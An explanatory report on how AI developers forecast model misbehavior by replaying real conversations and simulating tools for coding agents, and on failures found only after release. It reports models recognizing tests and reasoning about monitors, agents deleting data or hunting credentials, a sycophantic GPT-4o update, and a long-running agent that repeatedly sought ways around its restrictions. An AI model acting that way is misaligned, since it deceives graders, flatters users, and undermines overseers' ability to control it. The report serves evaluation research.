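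Another way to reduce the effect of an unrealistic environment is to compare two simulations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had both the new model and GPT-5.5 respond to the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations. If the environment makes both models' rates too low by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from about 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40 percent. OpenAI counted a difference as significant if one that large had less than a 10 percent chance of arising by luck. It didn't adjust for testing many behaviors, so up to two false alarms would be normal in a test of 20 behaviors.

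When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehavior. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had since changed the simulation too much. It says it will make such checks a priority. Without them, outsiders must rely on the results for the older models. The September card for GPT-6 Astra describes a replay of internal coding tasks, but apparently none of ChatGPT conversations.

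### Whether the model recognizes a replay

Realistic conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues tested how easily GPT-5.2 could recognize an evaluation by showing it records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation.

GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The ordinary tests included math problems, coding tasks and alignment tests, and were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

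A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning text. The model explicitly considered that someone might be evaluating its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases in two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018 percent of real conversations. Any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 62 to 76 percent of cases in the alignment tests and in 0.12 percent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

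Replay therefore largely avoids the errors that could arise when a model recognizes a test, at least for GPT-5.2 in chat. But a simulation that looks real to the model can still produce a wrong forecast, as it did for calculator hacking. And models that recognize a test don't always behave differently, as Hsu and Arnesen found with agents.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of files, websites and other programs. The developer often can't restore all of these to how they were. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, such as leaking private data.

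Williams and colleagues have another language model play the role of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the result that the command would probably have produced. It has four aids:

- The record of the original task. If the new model runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including temporary failures. These matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
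- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run many commands for real.
- A database of earlier tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4. A judge model then saw the real continuation of a task next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

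The result depends on how good the judge is. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged tests of newer models, the simulated version won 42 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol itself and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A stronger judge may detect flaws that the original one missed, but the tasks and agents had also changed.

Believable tool results are useful only if agents misbehave about as often in the simulation as in real work, and there is some evidence that they do. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, its rates of misbehavior were close to those in the original work, and most differences were small enough to be due to chance. The simulation also predicted more serious misbehavior for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff started using the model.

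OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. "Serious" means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often, so companies whose agents work near sensitive accounts may benefit less from the improvement.

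Astra also seemed to suspect more often that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed such evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work, which isn't a clean comparison because that work came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out all tasks in which Astra or Sol showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognized the test, though a model can recognize a test without writing that down. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter says that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, can prompt these suspicions in real work too.

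All these tasks come from OpenAI employees, and only from cases where the company could reconstruct the code. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about risks inside the company. A hospital that wants an agent to update patient records would need a test that replays hospital work with simulated hospital software.

### Replays by outside researchers

To see whether outsiders could use replay, OpenAI also tested it with WildChat. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each responded to 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the researchers compared the results with real use of ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

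This is a good result for conversations that were two or three years old, but individual forecasts can be far off. In a companion study with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 responses, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

Sheahan and Carroll linked six of their categories, including lying about tools and promising to do work in the background, to agent work. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure uses raw ratios, which can become very large when a behavior is very rare in one of the two sets. Since the average error for all kinds of misalignment was a factor of 3.6, a few extreme cases probably account for much of the difference. But forecasts for the six were also significantly worse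 on a second measure that allows for small counts.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because the judge can't tell from a confident answer whether the model had doubts.

A public collection lets researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that runs invented conversations designed to bring out serious misbehavior. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models in the same order.

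Sheahan and Carroll don't know why the agreement is so close. Ordinary conversations might reveal something general that also predicts serious misbehavior. Or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or giving in to users too easily, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about rare, dangerous failures. GPT-5.4 may also score other OpenAI models more leniently. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

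An outsider can run such a replay but can't check its predictions, because only the developer knows the real rates. OpenAI has checked forecasts only for its own models. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so replaying it may predict ChatGPT's behavior better than Claude's or Gemini's. No other developer seems to have published such forecasts with their outcomes, and there seems to be no independent replication. Ivanov reports building alignment tests that were indistinguishable from real use, a related approach that doesn't test OpenAI's forecasts.

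Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies compare public collections of conversations with their private data and publish how well the two match. Outsiders would then know roughly how far to trust their own results without seeing the private conversations. The public collections would have to be newer than WildChat and include long conversations and tool use.

### Does replay solve the coverage problem?

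Williams and colleagues argue that with replay, coverage is largely a practical matter of simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the failures in them. This is a big improvement over tests limited to what their writers think of. If people already ask ChatGPT about goat diseases in Swahili, a large enough sample of conversations will include those questions.

However, the sample can include only what the developer collects and is willing to use, so a larger sample from the same source would have the same gaps. The ChatGPT study left out Codex use and temporary chats, in addition to API traffic and the other exclusions already mentioned. The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol left out all conversations that weren't purely text.

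Even when the sample includes a context, failures there can have little effect on the overall rate. Williams and colleagues give no rates by language, field or kind of user in the main text or appendices. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from Swahili-speaking teenagers and GPT-5.4 gives unsafe self-harm advice in 10 percent of these. The sample of 700,000 would contain about 70 of their conversations, with seven failures. Those seven would raise the overall self-harm rate from the observed 3.7 per 100,000 to 4.7, a factor of less than 1.3, which is smaller than the median forecasting error. The audit would probably not report the problem either, because it looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and unsafe self-harm advice is already on the list.

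A breakdown by language and age would make the same failures obvious. At the average rate, 70 conversations should contain almost no cases of unsafe self-harm advice, so seven would stand out. OpenAI already identifies users' main languages for its statistics and predicts which users are under 18, so it could look for such patterns internally even if it couldn't publish results for small groups.

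A breakdown by language would be less helpful for milder problems. A language with 1 percent of traffic would have about 7,000 conversations in the sample. At GPT-5.4's observed rates, these would contain about four cases of harassment and fewer than one of violent content, so a rate twice as high as in English would be very hard to detect. Stratified sampling could supply more conversations from that language.

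The check after release also can't reveal mistakes by the judge model, because the same judge produces both the forecast and the observed rate. If the true rate in Swahili is 20 per 100,000 and the judge misses half the cases, replay may forecast 10 and the check may find 10, so the forecast would look perfect although both numbers were wrong. Swahili speakers would have to grade some of the conversations to catch the error, which is difficult when the conversations are private.

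Finally, old conversations can't contain uses that the new model makes possible. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well replay works after a sudden change in a model's abilities. If a developer gives its chatbot access to people's bank accounts for the first time, none of last month's users will have asked it to pay a bill. The developer would have to write tests for this use by hand or start with a small trial. It could use replay once the trial had produced real conversations, but the first users would already have been exposed to some of the risk.

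## Failures found only after release

Some failures, such as calculator hacking, are found only once people are using a model. Such an incident is like a medical case report, in which a doctor describes one patient's unexpected reaction to a drug. A good case report can establish that a problem exists, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the patients who took the drug without trouble.

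The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, which has published several accounts of what went wrong. That doesn't mean its models fail more often than other companies' models, since those companies may not disclose their failures.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

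OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the tests the company used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. Many ordinary users had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier and that the tests did not cover.

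OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of real users. But it judged the results by thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and people often like a model that agrees with them. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI was therefore training the model partly on user approval and then using user approval to check the result, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed.

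Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. But the testers' warning was vague: nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. The failure came mainly from a gap in what the tests measured, and partly from OpenAI discounting a weak warning.

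OpenAI then added a sycophancy test, on which lower scores are better. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64 percent. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones, so the test gave a fairly good idea of the change in real use. However, OpenAI didn't publish a score for the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell whether the new test would have caught its sycophancy.

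### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The company said it was sharing this because of recent cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises.

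One such case is the subject of a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected self-harm content in 377 messages. But the company's moderation system rated the last image he sent as having a 0 percent risk of self-harm, according to the complaint as described by Tech Policy Press. If this account is right, the system missed a crucial warning sign after many others had been detected.

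OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before using it. Those repeated referrals are compatible with the weakness OpenAI had described, in which a safeguard works repeatedly and then fails.

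According to PPC Land, the lawsuit also cites tests in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts about self-harm but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. The same figures appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), along with a score of 84.9 percent for a second kind of self-harm conversation. GPT-4o's score for nonviolent illicit requests fell further, from 98.3 to 57.3 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because OpenAI deliberately made the newer test, with the longer conversations, harder. To isolate that effect, an evaluator would have to send the same request both on its own and late in a long conversation.

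OpenAI published these scores about 15 months after it released GPT-4o. The company says it learned about the weakness "over time" but doesn't say when, so it isn't clear whether it had seen the problem in tests before the problem became public.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still developing ways to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. It finished two tests that fall and ran them on the August model. The model passed 27.3 percent of the mental health test and 50.7 percent of the emotional reliance test, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

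The tests in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), like the company's other hard prompts, consist of cases that its existing models were handling badly. Choosing cases this way can exaggerate later improvements. The report also estimates the improvement in real traffic, which allows a rough check on the test results.

| Subject | Failures in test, August model | Failures in test, October model | Drop in test | Estimated drop in traffic |
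|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |

The improvement was larger in the test than in traffic for the two subjects that were new to the standard tests. It was about the same in both for self-harm, which OpenAI had tested for years.

OpenAI created a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations, and estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in them. By May 2026 it was also testing for risks that become clear only over several separate conversations, which a test that grades each conversation on its own would miss. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50 percent within long conversations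 and by 39 percent across conversations. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50 percent improvement could mean going from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

OpenAI had to sample its traffic to find out how common such conversations are. It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people. OpenAI didn't publish how many of them received a bad response, and that number can't be determined from lawsuits.

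### An agent in internal use

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable on its own and only the whole sequence was a problem.

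OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods, so they did not cover these failures. The company noticed the failures because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole task instead of single actions.

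OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones that were missed to be minor. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same kinds of incident. OpenAI also saw no serious circumvention during several weeks of renewed use, which is more reassuring. But it doesn't say how many tasks the model did in that time, so outsiders can't calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

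Tests aren't always too lenient, though. In the study by Hsu and Arnesen, agents behaved worse in tests than in real use.

### Caste bias

Well-documented failures from outside the English-speaking world are much harder to find. One concerns caste, a hereditary system of social rank in India. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, reports that ChatGPT-5 often completed the sentence "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", the name of a historically oppressed group. When asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin", the caste traditionally ranked highest. Over thousands of prompts, the model tended to associate a few upper-caste surnames with jobs such as engineer or professor.

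The sentences were in English, so the missing context was Indian society rather than an Indian language. The week GPT-5 came out, OpenAI reported bias results for its gpt-oss models on BBQ, a benchmark of social biases in the English-speaking United States with no caste category.

Researchers found this bias because they were looking for it. If a model rated a Dalit applicant's résumé slightly lower than an otherwise identical one with a Brahmin surname, the applicant would probably never find out. OpenAI announced new tests after each of the other three failures, but it doesn't seem to have announced one for caste.

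### Why incident databases have similar gaps

Researchers collect reports of AI failures in public databases, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Evaluators could use these to find contexts that their tests leave out, but the databases have many of the same gaps. The AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language media, and its counts reflect reporting habits more than how often harms occur, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A single volunteer often submits many of the reports about an incident, and one volunteer described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out.

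AIAAIC has a similar imbalance. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries account for 60 percent of its incidents. Part of the imbalance may reflect a real difference in harm, because people in those countries may use AI more. But many people use ChatGPT in other languages, so nearly all the harm is unlikely to happen to English speakers.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages that a harm has to pass through to enter a database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people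 from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose a harm to an English speaker has an 80 percent chance of passing each of six stages, and a harm to a Swahili speaker has a 50 percent chance. About 26 percent of the English speakers' cases would reach the database, compared with 1.6 percent of the Swahili speakers'. A database with 100 English cases and ten Swahili ones would represent about 380 harms to English speakers and 640 to Swahili speakers.

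Databases also tend to miss harms that build up slowly. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone can report. Tests with single messages miss the same kind of harm. Every record in the study comes from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none contains a child's own account.

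### Can developers fix the gaps as reports come in?

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, published in September 2026, accepts that fixing failures as people report them helps, but argues that this works only for the failures that get reported. Such fixes might make the gaps in developers' tests matter less over time, but responding faster would then mostly help the people whose problems developers already hear about.

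One of the paper's examples from other fields is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device failed to detect. Researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but nobody fixed it. The failure was therefore partly that people discounted a known problem, which better coverage alone would not have prevented.

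In the paper's own experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses in five other languages but none in English. Of the 35 unsafe responses, 24 came from the 125 prompts that included background material and 11 from the other 250. The reported p-value of 0.0013 for the difference between English and the other languages treats all 375 prompts as independent, although they are 75 prompts in five translations. Even if the translations counted as only 75 prompts with seven failures, the average per language, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.007. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but errors in translation or grading could. A small model graded the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked those in Yoruba.

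The paper lists three results that would count against its argument:

- An automated attacker working from an English-centered list of harms finds local harms as often as evaluators from the places concerned.
- The harms that English tests miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and legal systems.
- Incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers deal with harms in other languages as quickly as those in English.

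The experiment is relevant only to the second of these, and only for one model. Koyejo and colleagues found several models that did worst in English, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

The evidence from the databases supports the paper on the third point, but databases may matter less than the paper assumes. OpenAI noticed the sycophantic update through user feedback and its own monitoring, and the agent's failures through monitoring alone. Those channels could also be better at catching problems in English than in other languages. A developer could check this by comparing how long it takes to fix problems that users report in different languages, but none seems to have published such a comparison.
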